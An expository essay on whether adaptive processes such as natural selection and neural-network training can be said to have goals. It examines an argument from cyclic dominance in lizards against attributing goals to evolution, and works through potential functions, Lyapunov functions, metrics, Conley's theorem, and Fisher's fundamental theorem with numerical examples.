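# Potential functions and cyclic dynamics as conditions for attributing a goal to an adaptive process

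## The argument that a process that cycles has no goal

An adaptive process changes a population or a model step by step according to how well its variants do. One example is natural selection, in which traits spread because organisms that have them leave more offspring than organisms that don't. Another is the training of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An algorithm alters these numbers a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Biologists, philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a process can itself have a goal, as distinct from the organisms or programs it produces.

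The standard view is that evolution has no goal. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) holds that Darwinism requires biologists to give up the idea of evolution as goal-directed, though the organisms it produces do behave in goal-directed ways. Wilson, reviewing Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* under the same title, reports a related distinction. Biologists may treat an organism as an agent (a cactus grows spines in order to survive), or they may treat natural selection itself as the agent. Okasha thinks the second habit often leads to confusion.

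Writers on AI safety have attributed a goal to evolution more freely. *Evolution*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, describes evolution as having one clear criterion, relative reproductive fitness, and treats it as the model case of a "single monotone optimization criterion", where monotone means that it only moves one way. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used evolution as an analogy for machine training. They wrote that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. They added in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

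Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in the 1970s looked at how a system behaves to explain what makes it goal-directed. Nagel settled on two marks, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means reaching the same course or end from many starting points, and persistence means returning to a course after a disturbance. Nagel's standard example, as Okasha retells it, is the human body keeping the water content of its blood at about 90%.

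### How selection and training change a state

The state of an adaptive process is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. If 70% of the plants in an orchid population have yellow flowers and 30% have purple, the population's state is the pair (0.7, 0.3). The fitness of a type, such as the yellow-flowered plants, is its rate of reproduction, for instance the average number of surviving seedlings per plant.

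These orchids offer no nectar, and their pollinators learn to associate a flower's colour with the lack of it. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* (Christie and McNickle, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers varied the proportions of the two colours and found that each colour's fitness fell as it became more common. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common the types are. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) gives an older example from the geneticist Ronald Fisher, the sex ratio. Parents who produce the rarer sex have an advantage, because males as a group and females as a group contribute equally to the next generation's genes.

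Biologists often picture selection as a climb over a landscape whose height is fitness. With constant fitnesses the landscape stays put. Under frequency dependence, as Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak (2013), in *Density games*, put it, the landscape changes as the population moves over it. Their paper also gives the standard rule for the movement, the replicator equation:

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here yᵢ is the frequency of type i, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the mean fitness of all types, weighted by frequency. The left-hand side is the rate at which the frequency changes. Suppose that in the orchid population yellow has frequency 0.7 and fitness 1, while purple has frequency 0.3 and, because it is rarer, fitness 2. Mean fitness is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. Yellow's frequency then changes at the rate 0.7 × (1 − 1.3) = −0.21 and purple's at 0.3 × (2 − 1.3) = +0.21. The two rates cancel because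 the frequencies add up to one. As purple spreads, its advantage shrinks, and the change stops when both colours have equal fitness.

Training a network follows a different rule. The state is now the list of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, and the loss measures how badly the network does its task with those weights. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. Subtracting one tenth of the slope from w brings it to 0.6 and the loss to 5.76. The next step brings w to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in general use, estimates the slope from a random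 sample of the training data at each step.

In this toy model, each value of the weight w has a fixed loss, regardless of the weight's earlier or later values, whereas a yellow orchid has no fixed fitness. The argument against evolutionary goals starts from this difference, but the difference alone gives it little support.

### Fowler's argument

Stephen Fowler made the argument in a draft posted online for comment. He started from Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on some objective function, and that explicitly represents that function. Learning algorithms qualify under this definition because they search through possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

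Fowler denied that evolution fits the definition, partly because nothing in nature holds an explicit representation of fitness. As a weaker reason, Fowler added that nobody can point to a thing called evolution that is separate from the changing population. Fowler's remaining argument was that evolution is not "conservative", a term borrowed from physics.

On a map, an arrow at every point can show the direction and strength of the push on a ball placed there. The field of arrows is conservative if the slope of a single function gives every arrow, as on a mountainside, where the function is height. With enough friction, a ball on the mountain rolls down to some low point and stops. Height also ranks the points of the map, with ties between points that are level. Fowler's contrasting case was a theme-park ride in which underwater fans drive an artificial river around a level loop. A ball in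 that river circles for as long as the fans run. Someone who watched only a short stretch could describe the ball as rolling downhill, but no assignment of heights makes this true of a whole lap, because the ball would have to end lower than it began, and it ends at the same point.

Fowler gave the side-blotched lizard as a living example and referred readers to a talk by the mathematician John Baez, *Biology as Information Dynamics* (Baez, 2017). Baez describes males with three throat colours, each of which beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange, a pattern called cyclic dominance. Orange males therefore spread when blue males are common, yellow males spread when orange males are common, and blue males spread when yellow males are common. Sinervo and Lively, whose abstract Hilbe (2025) reproduces in lecture slides,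 found that the frequencies of the colours oscillated in this way in the field over six years.

Put as numbered premises, the argument is short.

1. A process has a goal only if its changes climb some scalar function of its state, meaning a function that assigns a single number to each state.
2. Selection with cyclic dominance climbs no such function.
3. So selection with cyclic dominance has no goal.

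Fowler did not number the steps of the argument, and the draft's own conclusion is a milder warning that evolution differs from machine training in ways that make it a risky analogy. But the draft does infer directly from evolution not being conservative that it has no underlying goal, and that step needs premise 1. This inference is valid if both premises are included, so anyone who thinks evolution has a goal has to reject at least one of them. Others had already attacked the analogy on different grounds. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objected that what animals learn in a lifetime dies with their generation, while selection only shifts the balance of traits slightly.

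Fowler gives little argument for premise 1, but its appeal is easy to see. If a process has a goal, some of its states ought to count as further along than others. Height supplies such an order on the mountain. On a circular river, every point is both ahead of and behind every other, and it is hard to see what progress could be. The premise also rules out a trivial way of attributing goals to everything. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can credit any system, even a brick, with the objective of doing exactly what it does. That objective scores the brick's actions, whereas the premise requires a scalar function of the state, and no such function can make every movement round a closed loop count as an improvement.

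Still, neither of Nagel's marks, persistence and plasticity, mentions such a function. They concern what a system does after a disturbance or from a new starting point, which leaves open whether every system that has them must also increase some function. Premise 1 is therefore a substantive claim, and accepting the classic account of goal-directedness does not commit someone to it.

A short proof supports premise 2. If a population moves from state A to B to C and back to A, and some function F rises with every change, then F(A) < F(B) < F(C) < F(A). No number is less than itself, so no such F exists.

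The proof requires the population to return to A. If each lap runs slightly inside the last, the path spirals towards a centre and never returns to the same state, and the argument so far does not rule out a function that rises all the way in. Cyclic dominance describes only which type beats which, so we need the equations of the particular case to tell whether the laps close. The rock-paper-scissors model that Baez uses has a steady state that is not an attractor, meaning that nearby populations do not settle into it. Whether a population has returned also depends on what the state includes. A lizard population may recover its old mix of throat colours after its other genes have changed, in which case it has returned to the same state only if the state consists of throat colours alone.

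Premise 2 is narrower than some of Fowler's wording, which rests the case on the fact that evolution's target shifts with the things that are evolving. This is true of all frequency-dependent selection, but a moving target does not entail cycling. The orchids and the sex ratio, for example, tend towards a balance and stay near it. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, makes a similar distinction for a related notion, the function of a trait. Okasha defends the theory that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. The theory applies straightforwardly where frequency-dependent selection takes a population to a stable equilibrium, but Okasha writes that matters are different where it does not.

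A population whose mean fitness falls does not establish premise 2 either. Svensson and Connallon credit the geneticist Sewall Wright with the discovery that selection need not maximise mean fitness, but mean fitness is only one function of the state, and premise 2 denies that selection climbs any function. The conclusion also applies only where the premise does. One reader of the draft cited coelacanths and horseshoe crabs, which have kept much the same form for a very long time, as evidence that selection does act as an optimiser locally. Cycling lizards are evidence against the much bolder idea that all selection everywhere climbs a single function, but they do not refute this local claim.

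### The companion claim about training

Fowler's contrast between evolution and machine training involves a second argument. According to this argument, SGD on a single loss moves steadily along one scalar function of its state, the loss, so it has a goal, unlike selection among the lizards. (Premise 1 is about climbing, and SGD lowers the loss, but lowering the loss raises its negative.)

The two halves of that verdict need different premises. The words "only if" in premise 1 make climbing a function necessary for having a goal, so a process that climbs nothing has no goal. But a necessary condition may not be sufficient. A petrol engine needs fuel to run, for example, but it also needs a spark. Premise 1 and the fact that SGD descends its loss therefore don't establish that SGD has a goal. That conclusion needs a separate premise, that climbing a scalar function is sufficient for having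 a goal. This premise has awkward cases of its own, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, losing height all the way down.

A philosopher can therefore accept one half of the contrast without the other. If having a potential function is necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, then the lizards' selection has no goal, given premise 2, but SGD may or may not have one. If it is sufficient but not necessary, then SGD has a goal, provided that it descends its loss, but the lizards' selection may or may not have one. If it is neither, the contrast needs a different argument.

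Whether a process moves steadily along a function does not depend on whether that function is written down anywhere in the system, although Fowler's draft treats these as one issue. A reader replied with the example of a rule for approximating one divided by the square root of a number x, which repeatedly replaces a guess y with y × (1.5 − xy²/2). For x = 4, the answer is 0.5, and a first guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472 and then about 0.498. The error, measured by |x − 1/y²|, falls from 2.25 to about 0.49 and then to 0.04, yet this quantity appears nowhere in the rule.

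A process can also represent its payoffs explicitly and still cycle. A computer simulation of rock-paper-scissors competition keeps a table of payoffs in memory and consults it at every step, yet the frequencies can still cycle. Fowler came to agree that the demand for explicit representation needs changing, and lost a good deal of confidence in the wider argument after the same reader asked about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained against itself. But premise 1 concerns only whether there is a function of the state that the changes increase, and a process can pass or fail that test whether or not its objective is written down.

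## Potential functions, Lyapunov functions and conserved quantities

Premise 1 requires that a process climb some scalar function of its state, which can mean two things. The process may always move in the direction of steepest increase, like a hiker going straight up a slope, in which case the function is called a potential function. Or it may gain height with every step but rarely move in the steepest direction, like a hiker on a zigzag path, in which case the function is called a Lyapunov function. A function that stays constant along the whole route is called a conserved quantity.

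They usually work with functions that fall, as a loss does, and the examples below mostly follow them.

### Honey, air and no friction

Imagine a marble in a bowl of honey. It creeps straight down the side, faster where the side is steeper. Its position is its whole state, and the slope of the bowl at that position determines where it goes next and how fast. In this idealised case height is a potential function, which is a scalar function of the state whose gradient, in a stated measure of distance, gives the direction and speed of change everywhere. The gradient is an arrow that points in the direction of steepest ascent and is as long as the slope is steep. A process that descends a potential V follows the rule

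dx/dt = −∇V(x)

where x is the state and ∇V is the gradient of V. Venturi, in *Conservative and gradient systems*, a set of course notes, calls any process of this form a gradient system.

Without the honey or any friction, the marble rolls from side to side forever. Its state must now include its velocity as well as its position, because a marble at the bottom of the bowl may be lying still or rolling fast. The marble's energy, which combines its height and its speed, is a conserved quantity, a scalar function of the state that stays constant along every path. Venturi adds that the function must not be constant over any whole region of states. Without that condition, a function that assigns 7 to every state would be a conserved quantity of every process.

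With a little friction, the marble rocks back and forth in ever smaller swings until it stops. Its height goes up and down, but its energy never rises. Energy is now a Lyapunov function, a scalar function of the state that moves in one direction along every path until the path settles. It need not determine which way the path goes. A Lyapunov function is strict if it falls at every state except the rest points, where the process stands still. The marble's energy fails to be strict only at the top of each swing, where the marble pauses and friction takes no energy from it for an instant. These states are not rest points, because the marble is about to roll back.

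*A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, by McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, covers all these cases with one formula, dx/dt = L(x)∇V(x), where L is a matrix that turns and stretches the gradient arrow ∇V. If L turns the arrow by a right angle, the state moves along a contour line of V, and V is conserved. If the turn is always more than a right angle, the state moves to lower contours, and V is a strict Lyapunov function. If L reverses the arrow, the state moves straight downhill, and V is a potential in the ordinary measure of distance. Every potential is therefore also a strict Lyapunov function, but not every strict Lyapunov function is a potential.

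The word "conservative" has two meanings here. When Fowler denied that evolution is conservative, he meant that its field of arrows has no potential. In dynamical systems theory, a conservative system is usually one with a conserved quantity, and Venturi warns that gradient systems are in general not conservative in this sense. The marble in honey, for example, has a potential but continually loses height. The frictionless marble is conservative in this sense because it conserves its energy, and it never settles.

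### Two tests for a potential

Closed loops can be used to test whether a process's arrows are the gradient of some function. The circulation around a loop is the sum, over its whole length, of the part of the arrow at each point that points along the loop. If the arrows are the gradient of a function, the circulation is the amount by which that function changes over one lap, which must be zero. Conversely, if the circulation is zero around every loop, the arrows are the gradient of some function. One can construct it by giving a starting state the value 0 and finding the value at any other state by summing the arrows in the same way along a path to it, since every path gives the same value.

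Checking every loop is impossible, but derivatives can show whether a potential exists. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each component of the arrow changes with each coordinate of the state. On a domain without holes, a potential exists exactly when this table is symmetric. For two coordinates, this means that the x-component must change with y at the same rate as the y-component changes with x. Venturi gives the example of the arrows (2xy, x²). The derivative of 2xy with respect to y and the derivative of x² with respect to x are both 2x, so a potential exists, and the arrows are the gradient of x²y.

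The arrows (−y, x), which point anticlockwise round the origin, have no potential function because the two derivatives, ∂(−y)/∂y = −1 and ∂x/∂x = +1, are not equal. Their circulation is also nonzero. On a circle of radius r centred on the origin, every arrow has length r and points along the circle, whose length is 2πr, so the circulation is 2πr².

The condition about holes matters for Fowler's river. Dividing each of these rotating arrows by x² + y² makes the two derivatives agree at every point except the origin, where the arrows are undefined. But the circulation round any circle centred on the origin is 2π. The origin is a hole, and a loop round it cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. A ring-shaped channel also has a hole in the middle, so the derivatives can agree at every point in the river without its flow having a potential.

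### How a potential depends on the measure of distance

Steepness is height gained per unit of distance, so the steepest direction depends on how one measures distance. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a mountaineer who has a skewed map and plans a route at right angles to its contour lines. This would give the steepest route on an accurate map, but the skewed map leads to a different one. Physical distances on the mountain determine which map is accurate, but there is no comparable standard for measuring distance between sets of network weights or flower-colour frequencies.

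A metric is a rule for the length of every small step, written as a symmetric matrix G that may vary from state to state. The gradient of V is then G⁻¹ multiplied by the vector of V's partial derivatives. Surace and colleagues work through the example of the cost (x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. Starting from x = 2, descent with ordinary distance in x takes x to about 1.82 after 0.1 units of time, while descent with ordinary distance in √x takes it to about 1.29 in the same time. Both processes lower the same cost and approach x = 1, but the second is much faster.

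With two coordinates, the metric can decide whether a potential exists at all. Consider the process

dx/dt = −3x + 2y, dy/dt = x − 2y

The derivatives to compare are 2 and 1, so the process has no potential in ordinary distance. But if a step in the y-direction counts as √2 times as long as an equal step in the x-direction, the y-component of every gradient is halved. The function V = 3x²/2 − 2xy + 2y² has the ordinary derivatives 3x − 2y and −2x + 4y. Halving the second and reversing both signs gives the rule of the process, so V is a potential for it in the new metric.

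The claim that a process has a potential is therefore incomplete until someone names the metric. Surace and colleagues point out that choosing a metric on n coordinates means choosing n(n + 1)/2 separate functions, or 500,500 for a state of a thousand numbers. They conclude that a model based on gradient descent predicts little about the path a system takes unless data or some further principle restricts the metric.

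Game theorists favour the Shahshahani metric for frequencies. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, found ordinary distance incompatible with the geometry of the replicator equation and used this metric instead. It divides the square of each change in frequency by the frequency, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a longer step than a rise from 50% to 51%. Up to scale, it is the Fisher metric, which statisticians have strong mathematical reasons to prefer. Surace and colleagues doubt that those reasons automatically carry over to biology.

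### A spiral that descends without a potential

If the right metric can rescue a process that fails the symmetry test, perhaps it can rescue every process with a Lyapunov function. A simple spiral shows that it can't. Let the state (x, y) change by the rule

dx/dt = −x − wy, dy/dt = wx − y

where w is a constant other than zero. The terms −x and −y pull the state towards the origin, which is the only rest point, and the terms with w carry it round. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate

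2x(−x − wy) + 2y(wx − y) = −2(x² + y²)

because the two terms in wxy cancel. This is negative everywhere except at the origin, so x² + y² is a strict Lyapunov function. If w = 2π, the state goes round once per unit of time, and each lap ends at about 37% of the distance from the origin at which it began.

In ordinary distance the process has no potential, because the two derivatives that would have to be equal are −w and w. To rule out every other metric, suppose that V is a potential in some smooth metric G. At the rest point the gradient of V is zero, and the Jacobian of the process is −G⁻¹H, where H is the matrix of V's second derivatives. An eigenvalue of the Jacobian is a number λ such that the Jacobian multiplies some nonzero vector v by λ, so −Hv = λGv. Multiplying both sides on the left by v\*, the conjugate transpose of v, gives −v\*Hv = λ(v\*Gv). Because H and G are real and symmetric,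 v\*Hv and v\*Gv are real, and v\*Gv is positive because every nonzero step has a positive length. So λ is real. But the eigenvalues of the spiral are −1 + iw and −1 − iw, which are not real, so no such V exists.

Bárta proves in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that if the Jacobian at a rest point is invertible and has a non-real eigenvalue, no twice-differentiable function is a potential for the process around that point in any continuous metric.

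However, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that a process with a strict Lyapunov function always has a metric, defined at every state except the rest points, in which that function is a potential.

The method is to construct a metric that fits the process. At each state, any small step splits into a part along the process's own direction and a part along the contour of the Lyapunov function. Under the new metric, these two directions are perpendicular, and the squared length of the process's velocity equals the rate at which the function falls. The path that the process already takes is then the path of steepest descent.

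For the spiral, with (x² + y²)/2 as the function, a small step that moves the state outwards by a and anticlockwise by b has squared length a² + (b + wa)² in the new metric. At a point on the x-axis, a step of ordinary length s parallel to the x-axis leads straight outwards, and its new length is s√(1 + w²), or about 6.4s when w = 2π. At a point on the y-axis, the same step runs along a circle, and its new length is s. These two lengths stay the same however close the points are to the origin, so the metric can't be extended continuously to the origin, because it would have to give the same step both lengths there.

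Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, give three conditions, under mild assumptions, for a smooth metric to cover the rest points too. The function must fall at every state that isn't a rest point, the process must rest wherever the function is flat, and at each rest point the Jacobian must be symmetric in the measure of distance given by the function's second derivatives. A process can meet these conditions with one function but not with another. Surace and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x with the Lyapunov function x⁴. The metric is then 4x², which would give steps at x = 0 no length, yet x²/2 is a potential for the same process in ordinary distance. The spiral does not meet the conditions with any function.

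A similar contrast appears in a process on proportions. Suppose people move among three rooms at random times, always from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, and the share of people in each room tends to a third. Brooks and Maas recall that relative entropy, a standard measure of the gap between the present and final shares, falls throughout any process of this kind. They credit Dietert with proving that it can be a potential only if the movement is reversible, meaning that once the shares have settled, as many people go from A to B as from B to A. One-way movement is not reversible, so relative entropy falls here without being a potential.

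The metric in the 2012 theorem isn't unique, either. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems*, a 2014 paper on networks whose members settle on a common value, notes that several metrics generally fit a given Lyapunov function. If a defender of premise 1 may choose any metric after seeing the process, then, away from rest points, "has a potential" means no more than "has a strict Lyapunov function".

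It is also unclear why a goal should require more than a strict Lyapunov function, which already supplies the order of states that made premise 1 appealing. On the spiral, every state nearer the origin counts as further along, and the process never goes back. We usually accept that a hiker is heading for the summit even when the path zigzags. This counts against the possible objection that a goal should explain the route as well as the end, as a potential can because it fixes the route when combined with its metric.

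### Processes on a single number

Spirals need at least two dimensions. If the state is a single number x on a line and its rate of change depends only on its present value, so that dx/dt = f(x), then the integral of f is always a potential that the process climbs. The state cannot cycle, because a line contains no loops and turning back would mean passing the same point in both directions, while f gives only one direction at each point.

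The orchids are a case of this, because the frequency p of yellow flowers fixes that of purple ones. Suppose that each colour's fitness is 2.75 minus 2.5 times its frequency, which agrees with the earlier example of fitness 1 at 70% and fitness 2 at 30%. The replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = 2.5 p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

and its integral is 1.25p²(1 − p)². This function is about 0.055 at p = 0.7 and rises to about 0.078 at p = 0.5, where selection stops. In the Shahshahani metric the potential is 2.5p(1 − p) instead, with its peak in the same place. Every orchid's fitness shifts as the population changes, and selection still climbs a fixed function. In the replicator equation for one population, cycling takes at least three types, as in rock-paper-scissors.

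The result holds for any such process. A cooling cup of tea and a tyre losing air both descend a potential. When the state is one number, having a potential therefore does not distinguish processes with goals from processes without them.

It also depends on time being continuous. Gradient descent on a computer takes discrete steps, which can overshoot the minimum. For the loss kx²/2, where k is the curvature, the gradient is kx, so a step of size h takes x to x − hkx = (1 − hk)x. When hk = 2, this is −x, and the state alternates between x and −x forever.

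The model with loss (w − 3)² from the previous section has k = 2. It started at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. Other step sizes give these results:

| Step size h | w at the start and after one and two steps | Loss at the start and after one and two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.6, 1.08 | 9, 5.76, 3.69 |
| 0.9 | 0, 5.4, 1.08 | 9, 5.76, 3.69 |
| 1.0 | 0, 6, 0 | 9, 9, 9 |
| 1.1 | 0, 6.6, −1.32 | 9, 12.96, 18.66 |

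At 0.9 the weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other, yet the loss falls exactly as it does at 0.1. At 1.0 the loss is a conserved quantity. The weight returns to its starting point every two steps, so by the closed-loop argument no other function can fall at every step either. At 1.1 the loss grows without limit. The valley is the same in all four rows, so a process can use the slope of a loss function without descending the function. This also applies to neural networks.

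The stepping rule causes this problem. McLachlan and colleagues describe discrete stepping rules that keep a Lyapunov function decreasing. For this loss, one of these rules uses the average of the slopes at the start and end of the step instead of the slope at the start alone. With a step size of 1.0, it moves the weight directly from 0 to 3.

### Conley's theorem

Every process has a function that never rises along its paths, since any constant function qualifies. The definition of a Lyapunov function in *A Conley-type decomposition of the strong chain recurrent set* (2017) requires only that the function not increase with time, so both constant functions and conserved quantities satisfy it. For a process that circles the origin at a fixed distance, x² + y² differs from one circle to another but stays the same along each, so it meets the definition even though the process makes no progress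 in lowering it.

In 1978 Charles Conley proved that every flow on a compact space has a continuous function that strictly decreases along paths outside the recurrent states and is constant on each connected piece of the recurrent ones. A flow is a process in continuous time whose present state determines its whole path. A compact space is, roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges, such as the set of all possible proportions of three throat colours. In *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, Norton (1995) proposed that title as the name for Conley's result.

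"Recurrent" is used broadly here. A state is chain recurrent if one can leave it and return by following the process with occasional small jumps, however small the jumps must be. Conley had in mind processes such as the fluctuation of animal populations, for which only rough equations are available.

Norton illustrates the idea with movement on a circle that has one rest point at the top and another at the bottom. Suppose points travel up the right side and down the left. A point on the right approaches the top but never passes it, so no path completes a lap. But a tiny push at the top sends the point down the left side, and a tiny push at the bottom sends it up the right again, so every state is chain recurrent and the function in Conley's theorem is constant on the whole circle. No continuous function could decrease along the movement on both sides, because it would have to be lower at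 the top than at the bottom on one side and higher on the other. If points travel up both sides instead, only the two rest points are chain recurrent, and a function can decrease from the bottom of the circle to the top.

This extends the previous section's A-to-B-to-C-to-A argument against a Lyapunov function. A process can lack a strictly decreasing function even if no path returns to its starting state, provided that arbitrarily small disturbances would bring a path back to its start.

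But the theorem also shows that a process with a lasting cycle can have a function that falls along paths outside the cycle. Suppose the state turns steadily round the origin while its distance r from the origin changes at the rate r(1 − r²). States inside the circle r = 1 move outwards, states outside it move inwards, and states on it keep circling. The function (1 − r²)² falls along every path that starts off the circle, except at the origin, which is a rest point. It equals 9 at r = 2 and 0 on the circle. The circle is an attractor, so the process descends this function as it approaches the cycle, but no function can keep falling along the cycle itself.

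Later mathematicians removed most of the theorem's restrictions. *The random case of Conley's theorem* (2007) extends it to processes with random disturbances. *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) proves versions for continuous and discrete time on a very wide class of spaces, including non-compact ones. Lewis's definition also requires the function to take different values on any two recurrent states that small jumps cannot connect in both directions.

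Every process therefore meets the condition "its changes climb some scalar function" if constant functions count. Excluding them is not quite enough, because a conserved quantity can differ between paths but stays constant along each one, so the function must change along at least one path. Even then, the condition is trivial if the state includes a clock, because every process climbs the clock reading and never returns to the same state. A defender of premise 1 has to decide what belongs to the state before looking for a function, and has to leave out time.

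### Versions of premise 1

Premise 1 can thus be read as any of several claims, some stronger than others. A weaker version is easier to accept but makes premise 2 harder to establish, because one must then show that the lizards' selection does not climb even the weaker kind of function. The main versions, from strongest to weakest and stated for functions that rise, are as follows.

1. A process has a goal only if it follows the gradient of some function in a metric chosen beforehand. With ordinary distance, this rules out the process dx/dt = −3x + 2y, dy/dt = x − 2y, although it runs steadily to its rest point.
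2. A process has a goal only if it follows the gradient of some function in at least one smooth metric, rest points included. This readmits that process but rules out the inward spiral.
3. A process has a goal only if some function rises at every state except the rest points. This admits the spiral and rules out any process with a closed loop.
4. A process has a goal only if some function never falls along any path and rises along at least one. This admits a process that approaches a cycle from outside and then stays on it, but rules out one that only circles at a fixed distance. To use this version against the lizards, Fowler would have to show that selection climbs nothing even on the way to its cycle.

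## When natural selection increases mean fitness and when it does not

If selection increases some function of a population's state, mean fitness is the obvious candidate, because fitter types spread at the expense of less fit ones. Selection increases mean fitness in some standard models, even when fitness is frequency-dependent, but in others selection alone lowers it.

### Wright's adaptive landscape

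In 1932 Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over an adaptive landscape. In the version textbooks now use, each point is a set of gene frequencies, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with those frequencies. Selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. A population on a lower peak stays there because every path off it leads down first.

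The picture is accurate for a simple model of a sexual species. Take a single gene with two variants, or alleles, A and a. Each organism carries two copies, so its genotype is AA, Aa or aa. Organisms mate at random, and the genotypes differ only in their chance of surviving to breed, which doesn't depend on how common they are. If p is the frequency of A and w̄ is mean fitness, the change in p over one generation is

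Δp = [p(1 − p) / 2w̄] × dw̄/dp

Bourrat (2020) derives this result, which biologists call Wright's formula, in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*. The bracket is positive as long as both alleles are present, so p always moves in the direction that increases mean fitness.

Sickle-cell anaemia is the usual example. Two copies of the sickle-cell allele, a, cause the disease, while one copy protects against malaria. Suppose that in a malarial region the fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa are 0.8, 1 and 0.2. At p = 0.5, random mating produces the three genotypes in the proportions 25%, 50% and 25%, and mean fitness is 0.75. The slope dw̄/dp is 0.6, so p rises by 0.1 to 0.6 in the next generation, and mean fitness rises to 0.80. A generation later, p is 0.66 and mean fitness is 0.82. The population settles at p = 0.8, where mean fitness peaks at 0.84.

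Mean fitness reliably rises in models of this kind. Wright's formula alone doesn't establish this, because a step in the right direction can still overshoot, as gradient descent does when its steps are too long. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, cites proofs of the result published in 1959 by Scheuer and Mandel and by Mulholland and Smith. It holds for any number of alleles, and Kingman published a further proof in 1961.

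### The Shahshahani metric

The one-gene model also has a version in continuous time, in which the alleles follow the replicator equation. An allele's fitness is the average fitness of the organisms that carry it. For A this is p times the fitness of AA plus (1 − p) times the fitness of Aa, so it depends on p even though the genotypes' own fitnesses are constant. In general, allele i has fitness

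fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the frequency of allele j and aᵢⱼ is the fitness of an organism that carries i and j. An organism with A and a is the same organism whichever allele one names first, so aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. Game theorists call a game with such symmetric payoffs a partnership game, because both players in any encounter receive the same amount.

Whether selection takes the steepest route up depends on the measure of distance. In the Shahshahani metric, a small change (v₁, …, vₙ) in the frequencies has the squared length

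v₁²/x₁ + v₂²/x₂ + … + vₙ²/xₙ

A process that climbs a function V by the steepest route in this metric follows the rule

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (∂V/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ∂V/∂xⱼ)

This is the replicator equation with ∂V/∂xᵢ in place of fitness. Selection therefore follows a gradient in the Shahshahani metric whenever the types' fitnesses are the partial derivatives of a single function. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) treats this theorem as central to the subject's geometry. In a partnership game, half the mean fitness is such a function, because differentiating ½Σaᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ with respect to xᵢ gives ½Σⱼ(aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)xⱼ, which equals fᵢ when aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ.

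Mean fitness then rises as fast as possible for a population moving at that speed, a result known as Kimura's maximum principle. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, stress that the principle is an exact theorem only in the Shahshahani metric. They plot a population of three types with constant fitnesses 3, 2 and 1. Mean fitness rises along the population's paths, but these are not the steepest paths when measured by ordinary distance.

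The orchids with yellow and purple flowers also play a partnership game. The fitnesses in the previous section's example correspond to a payoff of 0.25 for meeting a plant of the same colour and 2.75 for meeting one of the other colour. Selection raises mean fitness from 1.3, when 70% of the plants are yellow, to 1.5, when the colours are equally common, so frequency dependence alone does not prevent such an increase.

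### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so many readers thought Fisher had proved that selection never lowers mean fitness.

Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows where that reading goes wrong. Mean fitness can change because the frequencies change, and also because the types' own fitnesses change. By the product rule,

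df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) + Σ xᵢ (dfᵢ/dt)

Substituting the replicator equation into the first sum gives Σ fᵢxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which equals Σ xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² because the terms xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) sum to zero. The first sum is therefore the variance in fitness, which is positive whenever some types present are fitter than others. The second sum can be positive or negative, and it is zero only in special cases, such as when fitnesses are constant.

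For the orchids at 70% yellow, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The second sum is also 0.21, because yellow, still the more common colour, becomes fitter as it becomes rarer. The two sums are equal in every partnership game, so mean fitness in these games rises at a rate equal to twice the variance.

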